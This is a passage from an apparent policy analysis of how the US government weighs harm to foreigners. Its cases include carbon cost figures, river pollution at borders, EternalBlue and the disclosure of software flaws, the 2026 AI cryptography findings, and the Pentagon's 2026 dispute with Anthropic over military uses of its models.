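| Biden, from 2021 | Worldwide | 3% | $51 |
| Biden, from 2023 | Worldwide | 2% | $190 |
| Trump, second term | None | None | None |

(The figures are in the prices of slightly different years, so the gap between $50 and $51 means nothing.)

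The first Trump administration stopped counting foreign damage and also used a higher discount rate. GAO compared the old and new figures at the same 3% discount rate and found that dropping foreign damage cut the value from $50 to $7. Raising the rate to 7% cut it further to about $1, the low end that the Office of Senator Whitehouse (2020) publicized. Each change therefore divided the figure by roughly seven, although rounding makes the second ratio imprecise. Disregard for foreigners explains about half of this proportional fall, although some critics blamed it for the whole. The rest came from the higher discount rate, which also gives less weight to future harm to young Americans.

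The increase from $51 to $190 under Biden did not come from adding harm to foreigners, since both figures count harm worldwide. Values for a ton emitted in 2030, given in the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), help explain the increase. At a 2.5% discount rate, the value rose from $89 to $140 when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted newer research and methods. Lowering the rate to 1.5% raised it further, to $380.

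The $7 is 14% of the $50, although Americans are about 4% of the world's people, because the models measure harm in money and Americans have more of it to lose. The true share is uncertain, and Obama's working group put it between 7% and 23%. A domestic figure also misses harm that starts abroad and then reaches Americans, for example through lost trade.

Americans receive nearly all the gains from burning their own fuel and bear about 14% of the harm, so in the notation used earlier for AI projects, g is about 1 and h is about 0.14. A US government that ignored foreigners would accept about seven times as much damage for each dollar of gain as an impartial one would.

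### The rule on standing

In Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to add up the costs and benefits of a regulation. Under the 2003 version, agencies focus on effects on American citizens and residents. They may also analyse effects abroad, but must report them separately. OMB staff told the Government Accountability Office that this leaves agencies broad latitude. In 2019, the EPA published a side calculation that included worldwide climate damage, but did not base its decision on it.

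For most other harms, agencies have not used their latitude to count effects abroad. *Foreign Impacts and Climate Change* (Rowell 2015) points out that ozone from American factories kills Canadians every year, and that American cost-benefit analyses value those deaths at $0. Under the Obama administration's figures, preventing a Canadian death caused by carbon dioxide emissions would have justified about $4.7 million of American spending.

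Carbon was the exception in counting harm abroad. Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, found no earlier American regulatory analysis that put a money value on deaths American policy would cause in other countries. The nearest cases they give are an EPA analysis of mercury pollution, which described health benefits abroad without measuring them, and a NASA study of debris falling from the International Space Station, which considered deaths in other countries but put no money value on them.

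The Biden administration tried to make the exception more general. In November 2023 it replaced the 2003 text with OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023). According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, agencies had to consider all relevant effects of a regulation, including those arising through its impact on foreign entities. The new version recommended worldwide values for greenhouse gases and a 2% discount rate for long-term effects. It did not apply to final regulations until 1 January 2025. Thirty days later, in *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version.

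For carbon, the second Trump administration went further than the 2003 rule. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), a May 2025 memo from the White House's acting head of regulation, told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, to limit any analysis to domestic effects unless the law demands more, and not to put a money value on the damage even when they measure the emissions. Clark argued that the uncertainties are too great, including whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reported that the memo did away with the $190 figure.

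An agency that followed the 2003 rule would still have counted the roughly $7 of damage to Americans, but under the memo it counts no damage at all. A month later, the EPA proposed to repeal carbon limits on power plants, and its analysis put no dollar value on the climate damage (Chemnick, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, 2025).

In February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding, its 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten Americans' health and welfare, which had been the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars. It has since repealed the power plant standards too, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Cruel Disregard for People's Health*. In late October the administration announced that it would rescind limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production, as Zycher (2026) notes in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*. So as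 of late 2026, American regulators do not count harm to foreigners by default, and they give hardly any weight to the harm climate change does to Americans.

The EPA expects the repeal of the vehicle standards to save Americans money. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, by two economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, estimates that the repeal will cost Americans more than $700 billion over about 25 years. If that estimate is right, the repeal fails even a test that counts only Americans. Indifference to foreigners would then explain only part of what the government did, as at Chernobyl.

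### Should foreigners count?

Whether a government counts benefits abroad can matter less than it first appears. Rowell's example is the Clean Power Plan, Obama's 2014 proposal to limit emissions from power stations. The EPA expected it to cost $7.3 billion and to prevent $30 billion of climate damage worldwide. Only $2 billion to $7 billion of that damage would have been in the United States, which is less than the plan's cost. But cutting coal use also reduces soot and smog, and the EPA valued the resulting health benefits to people living in the United States at $25 billion or more, so the plan's total domestic benefits exceed its cost.

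In their 2014 paper *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Benefits*, the economists Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi defend counting only domestic benefits. They argue that Americans pay for American regulations, and that the laws and executive orders behind those regulations aim at the welfare of Americans. They also argue that a government that counted foreigners fully in every decision would have to rethink its budget, borders and defence, since a dollar usually does far more good in a poor country. No government does this, so counting foreigners fully for carbon alone looks to them like a way to reach a conclusion that officials already wanted.

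Rowell shares some of the legal worry. Agencies can do only what their statutes allow, and they had adopted the worldwide figure without checking whether each statute authorized it.

The main reply is based on self-interest. *Whose Benefits Count?*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, accepts that the Clean Air Act exists to protect "the Nation's air resources". But the act also provides for action on pollution that harms a foreign country, if that country does the same for the United States. Another statute directs agencies to support international cooperation on the environment.

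In a simple example, seven identical countries each suffer a seventh of the $49 damage from any ton emitted, and cutting a ton costs $20. A country that counts only harm to itself would avoid $7 of damage by cutting a ton, so it doesn't. If all seven cut a ton, each pays $20 and avoids $49 of damage. Counting harm to foreigners therefore also serves a country's own interest, provided that the others respond by cutting too. Gayer and Viscusi doubt that they would.

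The law professor Masur argues in *The Intractable Normative Complexities of Valuing Foreign Lives* that even if the American government valued every human life equally, the best regulation would be whichever one most encouraged China and India to cut their own emissions. That might mean counting Chinese and Indian lives in full, to show good faith, or acting as if they were worth nothing, so that both governments saw they had to sign a treaty to protect their own people. If Masur is right, the weight a government announces is partly a bargaining position and is weak evidence of how much it cares about foreign lives.

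Some governments count worldwide damage even though their own emissions matter much less. GAO's survey covered several of them, and Resources for the Future notes that Canada adopted the Obama administration's method, including its worldwide scope. Germany's estimate was several times higher, at $218 a ton for 2016, partly because it gives extra weight to losses among poorer people.

### What citizens would pay to protect foreigners

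A government can count foreign deaths in its cost-benefit analysis without giving foreigners standing. Dana (2011) argues in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements* that Americans lose something when people die or historic cities flood abroad, because they care about those people and places. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is supposed to count whatever citizens would pay for, so leaving out this loss is a mistake even on a strictly national view.

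Dana tested the idea with internet surveys. Separate groups of about 65 to 85 people said how much they would contribute to protect lives and settlements from climate change in one region: the United States, Europe, Africa, Asia or Latin America. Dana concludes that a value of zero for foreigners is "untenable". The groups were small, though, and people often promise more in surveys than they actually pay. The comparison between groups is more reliable than the amounts, because the exaggeration may be similar in each.

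*Valuing Foreign Lives* (Rowell and Wexler, 2014) makes this a general rule, arguing that by default a government should spend on protecting foreign lives what its own citizens are willing to pay to protect them. Rowell's later article explains how this differs from full standing by separating scope (where the harm falls) from economic standing (whose preferences set its price). The 2014 rule has worldwide scope, but only citizens' preferences set the price.

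That price might be low for a large disaster, because people's incomes limit the total they can offer, however many strangers are at risk. The AI project described earlier could kill ten million people, all of them foreign. If every American would give $1,000 to prevent those deaths, a generous assumption, the total is $330 billion, or $33,000 a life. That is about 1/360 of the official value of an American life. At that price, a government that expected $100 trillion from the project would go ahead at any risk of disaster below 99.7%.

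Giving foreigners full standing also raises the problem of how to value their lives in money. In 1995 a draft chapter for the UN's climate panel valued a death in a rich country at ten times a death in a poor one, because richer people will pay more to avoid a risk. India's environment minister called this "absurd and discriminatory", and the proposal was dropped. Bressler and Heal agree with the minister. Paying less to protect poorer people can make sense if they also pay for the protection, or if someone compensates them, but nobody compensates people in Niger for damage from American emissions. Bressler and Heal add that the treatment of carbon could set a precedent for other global risks, and mention safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

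### The weight implied by foreign aid

Foreign aid budgets are evidence of how much governments value foreigners' welfare in practice, beyond what people say in surveys. An extra dollar adds far more to the welfare of someone in one of the poorest countries than to that of an American, so a government that valued both equally would give away much more than the United States does. In *The Limitations of Decentralized World Redistribution*, Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2005) calculated that the actual amount of American aid implies a weight on the welfare of people in the poorest countries as little as 1/2,000 of the weight on an American. The only other explanation their model allows is that the government expects most of the money to be wasted.

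The 1/2,000 figure is probably too low for judging a dangerous project. Dana notes that the calculation leaves out military spending with a partly humanitarian purpose, such as the billions Congress spent on Kosovo. Private gifts count too, and Americans gave more than $1.8 billion after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Voters may not have chosen the level of aid knowingly, since in a 2001 survey they overestimated its share of the federal budget by a factor of 20 or more.

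Declining to help someone is also morally different from putting them in danger. Many people who give nothing to foreign charities would refuse to poison a foreigner's well for money. Aid spending reflects a government's willingness to help foreigners, while the decision to pursue an AI project that might kill people abroad depends on its willingness to endanger them.

### Dirty water at the border

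River pollution shows what harm governments are willing to inflict on other countries. Waste from a factory deep inside a country flows past that country's own towns, but if the factory is just upstream of a border, the river soon carries its waste into the neighbouring country.

Hilary Sigman's *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2002) used United Nations monitoring records from rivers around the world to study biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen that bacteria use up as they break down sewage and other organic waste. Sewage treatment lowers it, and it fades as the river flows, so a high reading usually means the source is nearby. After allowing for differences such as income and population, Sigman found levels about 40% higher at stations just upstream of an international border than at comparable stations elsewhere. The exception was the European Union, whose members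 share water laws, a court, and many other dealings in which a neighbour can retaliate.

Monitor placement may explain part of the gap, if governments tend to put monitors at borders where pollution is already in dispute. The gap also does not directly measure how much weight a government gives to harm abroad. Towns just upstream of a border use the river too, so even a government that cared nothing for its neighbours would have some reason to treat the sewage.

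Studies of Chinese provinces give stronger causal evidence, because researchers could compare the periods before and after the rules changed. A province is not a state, but its leaders decide how strictly to enforce pollution law, and the people downstream in the next province have no power over them.

In 2001 China's central government ordered provinces to cut their pollution. *Polluting Thy Neighbor* (Cai, Chen and Gong, 2016) studied counties along 24 major rivers from 1998 to 2008. It measured how activity in water-polluting industries changed after the order, relative to other industries, and compared that change in the last county before a river leaves a province with the change in other counties. Including other industries rules out a general boom in border counties, which would have raised activity in clean industries too. The last county had as much as 20% more water-polluting activity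 than otherwise identical counties, and its officials collected pollution fees less strictly. Provinces had met the order partly by moving pollution to where it would harm another province.

Later in the decade the central government began to grade provincial officials on water quality at provincial boundaries, and promotions depended on the grades. *Water Pollution Progress at Borders* (Kahn, Li and Zhao, 2015) compared monitoring stations there with stations elsewhere, before and after the change. Chemical oxygen demand, a similar measure of organic waste and the one used in the grades, improved at the boundaries, but levels of heavy metals, which are poisonous but did not affect the grades, did not improve.

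*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) shows that officials focused on the pollution they were tested on. Factories just upstream of a monitoring station discharged at least 57% less of this waste than factories just downstream, where the monitor could not detect their discharge.

Officials can quickly start to internalize harm to outsiders, without caring more about them, if a superior measures that harm and controls their careers. Chinese provinces answer to Beijing and European Union members answer to a court, but the United States and China have no authority above them.

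### How large the weight would have to be

No single weight fits this record. Outside climate policy, the official American weight on foreigners is usually zero, though aid implies a small positive weight. For carbon, the weight was full under Obama, zero under Trump, full under Biden and zero again under Trump, although the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide stayed the same. The weight is a policy choice that a new president can change within weeks.

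How much this matters depends on the disaster. The table varies the weight that the state in the earlier example gives to harm abroad. That state expects $100 trillion from success and values each American life at $11.8 million.

| Value of a foreign life, as a share of an American one | Risk threshold if everyone on Earth would die | Risk threshold if ten million foreigners would die |
| --- | --- | --- |
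| Zero | 2.5% | 100% |
| 1/2,000 | 2.5% | 99.9% |
| 1/100 | 2.0% | 98.8% |
| 1/10 | 0.75% | 89% |
| Equal | 0.1% | 46% |

Moderate concern for foreigners protects them least when no citizens of the owning state share the danger. If a disaster would kill everyone, giving foreigners a tenth of the weight of citizens makes the state much more careful, because there are about 24 foreigners for every American. If the disaster would be confined to other countries, the same weight still lets the state run an 89% risk.

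A national AI project might never have to decide formally how much to count harm abroad. Circular A-4 applies to regulations, and the executive order behind it exempts most rules about military and foreign affairs. Officials who ran a laboratory as a defence programme would not have to record the value they placed on foreign lives, so a later administration would have no figure to revise.

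## Secret software flaws: EternalBlue and the cryptography findings of 2026

The American government does have a written procedure for one kind of security decision that endangers foreigners. When an agency finds a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the maker, which will fix the flaw for users everywhere, or it can stay silent and use the flaw to spy. The current procedure dates from November 2017. Six months earlier, hackers had locked computers across Britain's health service using a flaw the American government had kept secret.

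### A flaw kept for five years

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, and it also helps protect the American government's networks. By about 2012 it had found a flaw in how Windows computers share files and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency used the tool for more than five years. Some officials thought the flaw so dangerous that they discussed telling Microsoft, but a former employee described the intelligence gathered with the tool as "unreal".

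In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The agency has never publicly explained how it lost them. It warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017, a month before the group published EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools. Many organisations had not installed the fix by 12 May, when WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands a ransom, spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. On 27 June Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the data.

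| Country | Some of the damage in 2017 |
| --- | --- |
| Ukraine | NotPetya wiped an estimated tenth of all computers and hit hospitals, power companies, airports and more than 20 banks |
| Britain | WannaCry cost the health service about £92 million; NotPetya cost the consumer goods firm Reckitt Benckiser $129 million |
| France | NotPetya cost the building materials firm Saint-Gobain $384 million; WannaCry stopped production at Renault plants |
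| Denmark | NotPetya cost the shipping company Maersk about $300 million |
| China | WannaCry reached nearly 30,000 institutions, by a Chinese security firm's count |
| Russia | WannaCry infected about 1,000 interior ministry computers; NotPetya hit the oil company Rosneft |
| United States | NotPetya cost Merck $870 million, FedEx $400 million (mostly through a Dutch subsidiary) and Mondelez $188 million |

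In England, WannaCry disrupted about a third of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and ambulances. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and the National Audit Office estimated that the health service cancelled around 19,000 appointments. Researchers at Imperial College London later compared hospital records and found no rise in deaths.

Most of the infected computers were outside the United States, but the financial loss was less concentrated abroad. The three American companies in the table lost about $1.46 billion in total. The White House estimated NotPetya's total damage at $10 billion, so Americans bore at least about 15% of it.

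The NSA's silence was only one cause of this damage. NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it spread to computers that had the fix, and the British trusts had ignored official warnings to update. But the fix was only two months old when WannaCry struck. If Microsoft had learned of the flaw in 2012, five years of routine updates and replacements would have protected nearly all of these machines. The United States has not compensated the foreign victims.

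### Who decides whether to disclose

The American government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. An agency that learns of a flaw not yet publicly known reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. Other agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If the agencies can't settle the matter, a board decides, by majority vote if necessary, and an agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council. The board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret every year.

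Ten bodies sit on the board: the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, the Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department.

Under the 2017 charter, the board considers how widely people use the product, how much an attack would hurt them, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw and how many users would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations. It also considers the government's relations with industry and other countries.

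The charter's list of considerations has no separate entry for foreign users. Its item on other countries covers the risk to American diplomacy if they found out that Washington had known of the flaw, not the harm the flaw could do to them. The charter's stated aims include protecting the public's interest in cybersecurity, core internet infrastructure and "the U.S. economy". The board could count a hospital in Leeds when it considers how widely people use a product, and the State Department could argue for the hospital's interests, but the charter requires neither.

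In practice, foreigners benefit because they use much the same software as Americans. A fix for Windows protects banks in Kyiv and Ohio alike, so a board that cared only about Americans would often make the right decision for everyone. Foreigners are least protected when few Americans use the product. Most Ukrainian companies used the accounting software that carried NotPetya, but hardly anyone in the United States did. If the NSA had found a flaw in that software, the board would have had almost no American users to weigh against the flaw's value for spying.

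The public record does not show how often the board chooses to keep a flaw secret. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws it reviewed, but that figure gives a flaw like EternalBlue the same weight as a trivial bug, and the agency did not say how long it had used the flaws before disclosing them. The government's first public count, for the 2023 fiscal year, was 39 disclosures, including ten flaws that had gone through the review process in earlier years. The report did not include the number of flaws still secret.

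### What a secret flaw is worth to each owner

Keeping a flaw secret does little harm if nobody else ever finds or steals it. In 2017 researchers at RAND studied about 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7% of them within a year. A Harvard team working with different data put the figure at 15% to 20%. Over five years, RAND's rate compounds to about 25% and Harvard's to between 56% and 67%. Neither estimate includes flaws that are stolen, as EternalBlue was.

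Suppose a flaw has a 25% chance of reaching an attacker within five years, and the attack would do $10 billion of damage, 15% of it to Americans. An owner that counted everyone's losses would keep the flaw secret only if the intelligence gained from it were worth more than $2.5 billion. If the owner counted only American losses, that threshold would fall to $375 million.

The two owners would disagree about flaws worth between those sums, but probably not about the most valuable ones. The NSA's budget was about $10.8 billion in 2013. If the agency's work is worth what it costs, a tool that supplied a twentieth of that value for five years was worth $2.7 billion, which is more than either sum. EternalBlue may have been worth that much, in which case an impartial owner might also have kept it. But an impartial owner would have had a much stronger reason than a national one to guard it well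 and to warn Microsoft at the first sign of theft.

### The cryptography findings

The dangerous cryptography findings of 2026 came from private labs rather than a spy agency. Cryptography keeps messages private and proves who sent them. Each method relies on a mathematical problem that should be practically impossible to solve without a secret key. If someone finds a faster way to solve that problem, every product that uses the method becomes less secure, no matter who made it.

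VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks between the labs and the government began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre that they were progressing on this mathematics much faster than expected. The labs had not cracked encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

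The NSA asked Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to pause. A Reuters report, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), says that all three did so, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The Information, a technology news site, reported OpenAI's pause on 30 November. Two days later the NSA issued a public warning.

The warning was addressed to the owners, operators and suppliers of America's most sensitive classified and military networks. It urged them to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) explains that they already faced a deadline, since any new equipment bought for these networks from 1 January 2027 must use such methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also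 told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites widely use.

On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies issued a joint statement for everyone else. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the algorithms. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists eight technology companies that backed the move to the newer methods.

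In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly to the American government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They also said that the weaknesses did not affect the official American post-quantum standards, and that they planned to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

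Britain learned of the discovery through its intelligence partnership with the United States. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that the centre had heard through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but referred journalists to the NSA on who had made it and why the details were secret. The NCSC published advice calling for urgent action and kept its existing deadlines. Countries without such a partnership had to rely on the public statements.

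| | EternalBlue | The cryptography findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who found the weakness | The NSA, by about 2012 | Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2026 |
| When the American government knew | At once | Soon after the discovery |
| When the public heard of it | March 2017, when Microsoft released a fix | 2 December 2026, without the names of the algorithms |
| How users can protect themselves | Install an update | Replace the method, which can take years |

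### Why an impartial owner might also keep the secret

Microsoft could release a patch for the flaw behind EternalBlue as soon as it had written one, but no company can patch a weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic method. Everyone who uses the method has to replace it. Britain has given its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030 to switch, and an American executive order sets the same year for federal agencies. If the labs published their attacks now, criminals could use them against anyone who had not yet switched.

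Those people live everywhere. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse, and people whose phones and browsers update automatically will get it too. Organisations with old equipment and little money will take longer, and many of them are in poorer countries. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he said would remain "the domain of national security". Secrecy helps prevent criminals from exploiting it, so a government that gave foreigners' interests full weight would also have withheld the methods for a time.

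Withholding the names of the affected algorithms is harder to justify. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) complained that the civilian agency responsible for American cryptographic standards had said almost nothing, and that experts who knew the details were, as Soghoian understood it, sworn to secrecy. A hospital that can afford to replace only one system this year needs to know which one to replace first. But naming the algorithms would show attackers where to look, and people are more willing to work on a hard problem when they know it has a solution.

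Vagueness also did harm. On 30 November Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on the newer post-quantum methods, and many people confused it with the secret findings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which the price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged and even specialists struggled to judge the danger.

### Should the research have stopped?

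Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research. In Fortune, Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued that cryptography is strong because researchers have spent decades attacking it in the open, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.)

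The best argument for the pause is that nobody can steal a result that doesn't exist yet. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would take the labs' work and use it to break encryption. The loss of EternalBlue supports that fear, because the NSA could not protect its own tool, and the AI companies are responsible for their own security.

But the pause delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, who also said that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those figures are right, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead, and American defenders would learn how serious the weaknesses are only shortly before Chinese researchers could find them independently. Two American labs found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third lab could too, although the companies have not said whether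 they found the same ones.

The NSA has a conflict of interest over weak encryption. It has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*), which they could read years later if they find a way to break the encryption. But the NSA collects foreign communications too, so the longer foreigners keep using a weak method, the more it might one day be able to read.

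Cryptographers have reason to worry about this, because documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had deliberately put a weakness into an official standard for generating random numbers. But there is no public evidence that the agency delayed the 2026 warning in order to spy, and VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies expected.

### If the state had owned the labs

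State ownership would have made little difference to when the American government learned of the findings, because the labs told it promptly, but more difference to who else knew. Three private companies held the information, their staff included foreigners, and reporters knew about OpenAI's pause before the NSA said anything. A national project could have classified the findings, as it could near misses, and shown them only to staff with security clearances.

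Past discoveries by government cryptographers suggest how long the secret might have lasted. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, worked out an encryption method that three academics in the United States reinvented and published four years later. It became RSA, which much of the internet went on to use. GCHQ did not acknowledge Cocks's work until 1997, but its secrecy kept the method from the public for only four years because the academics published it.

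A second discovery, in the 1970s, is closer to the events of 2026 because it was a way of breaking codes. Researchers at IBM were designing an encryption standard for the American government when they found a powerful method of attack. The NSA already knew about it and asked them to keep it secret. IBM made the standard resistant to the attack, which protected everyone who used it, in any country. But designers of other codes did not know what to guard against until two Israeli academics published the method around 1990, some sixteen years after IBM found it.

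A state that owned the labs in 2026 would probably have acted similarly. It would have secured its own classified networks, briefed close allies and steered everyone else towards the newer standards while explaining as little as possible. The NSA's warning of 2 December fits much of that description. The public might not have received the companies' statement three days later, which confirmed that the weaknesses were mathematical and that AI researchers had found them. The government would also have had no outside company urging it to move quickly, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they did.

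The decision whether to disclose would then have gone through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, if officials had treated an algorithm like a flawed product. The NSA would have run the secretariat, and its parent department would have had a vote. A president can rewrite the process's charter because it is a policy, not a law.

An owner of the labs could use their models to find new flaws as well as to decide what to do with old ones. Press reports in 2026 said that the NSA was using Mythos, an Anthropic model available only to approved organisations, to look for flaws in Chinese networks. Those networks run some of the same software as hospitals and banks around the world, so the search can turn up flaws that affect them too. AI could also find flaws much faster than a board can debate them one at a time.

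The NSA may get some of an owner's powers over cryptography without buying shares. According to Geo News, the agency was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive AI industry work and give it a first look at significant code-breaking results. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. Soghoian called the plan "nationalising" the research and predicted that it would fail because foreign companies would continue the work.

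Caputo and colleagues report that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, asked the companies to act in the interest of "the American people and the world". But he named only Americans when describing the administration's own aims. Under the proposed rules, some foreign cryptographers at the labs could have their own discoveries classified and lose the right to read them.

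## The American government and the private labs in 2026

In 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on what the American military could do with its models. Later that year, the NSA asked AI labs to pause their cryptography research because it feared what others might do with the results. The government owned none of these companies, but its demands give some idea of how it would act as an owner.

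### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed, and the facts it sets out were mostly undisputed.

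In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace its limits with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

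Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because he thought current AI systems made too many mistakes to control them, though he thought they might one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept.

The limit on surveillance protects only Americans. Amodei's statement supports using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence", so the limit doesn't protect a German whose movements are in the same commercial databases. The limit on weapons would protect anyone near a malfunctioning drone, and in American wars most of those people are foreigners, although Amodei mentions only the risk to "America's warfighters and civilians". On surveillance, then, a private company set the limit that the theory predicts a national owner would set, one that protects its own country's citizens, but the government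 wanted that limit removed.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon mainly argued that Congress and the courts determine what the military may lawfully do, and that a supplier that adds its own limits is overruling them. At a meeting on 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses.

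According to the court record, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. This helps the Pentagon's case, because commanders would not want to depend on such a call. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond the two limits, and the company had no technical means of enforcing those limits. It could not see what the military typed into Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems.

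The other reason was speed. In January Hegseth had sent commanders a strategy, Department of War (2026), which called military AI a race and told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers and users intend. The strategy set a target of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. It listed testing and certification as possible "blockers" to rapid use, and set up a board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. It also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract within 180 days.

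This is the contest effect as government policy. Hegseth told officials which way to decide whenever speed and reliability conflicted.

### The threats and the ban

At the end of the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might let an enemy sabotage or spy on military systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that its product was essential.

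Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth barred every military contractor from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, including on work unrelated to defence. The formal designations followed on 3 March under two laws. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "we are very close here".

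The government soon resumed working with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, its restricted model that can find software flaws, and was soon discussing with senior White House officials how to use it. Lin thought officials would not have behaved this way if they really believed Anthropic would poison its software.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A private owner in the simple model would have signed, because the people whom surveillance or a faulty weapon might harm are not its shareholders. Anthropic's refusal shows that a firm can give weight to harms that no court would make it pay for, though it may have been protecting its reputation with customers and staff.

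The refusal probably did little to prevent those harms, though, because when labs compete for the same customer, one that refuses a use mainly loses the contract. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. OpenAI and the Pentagon said the deal included safeguards, which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to staff.

### Two courts, two answers

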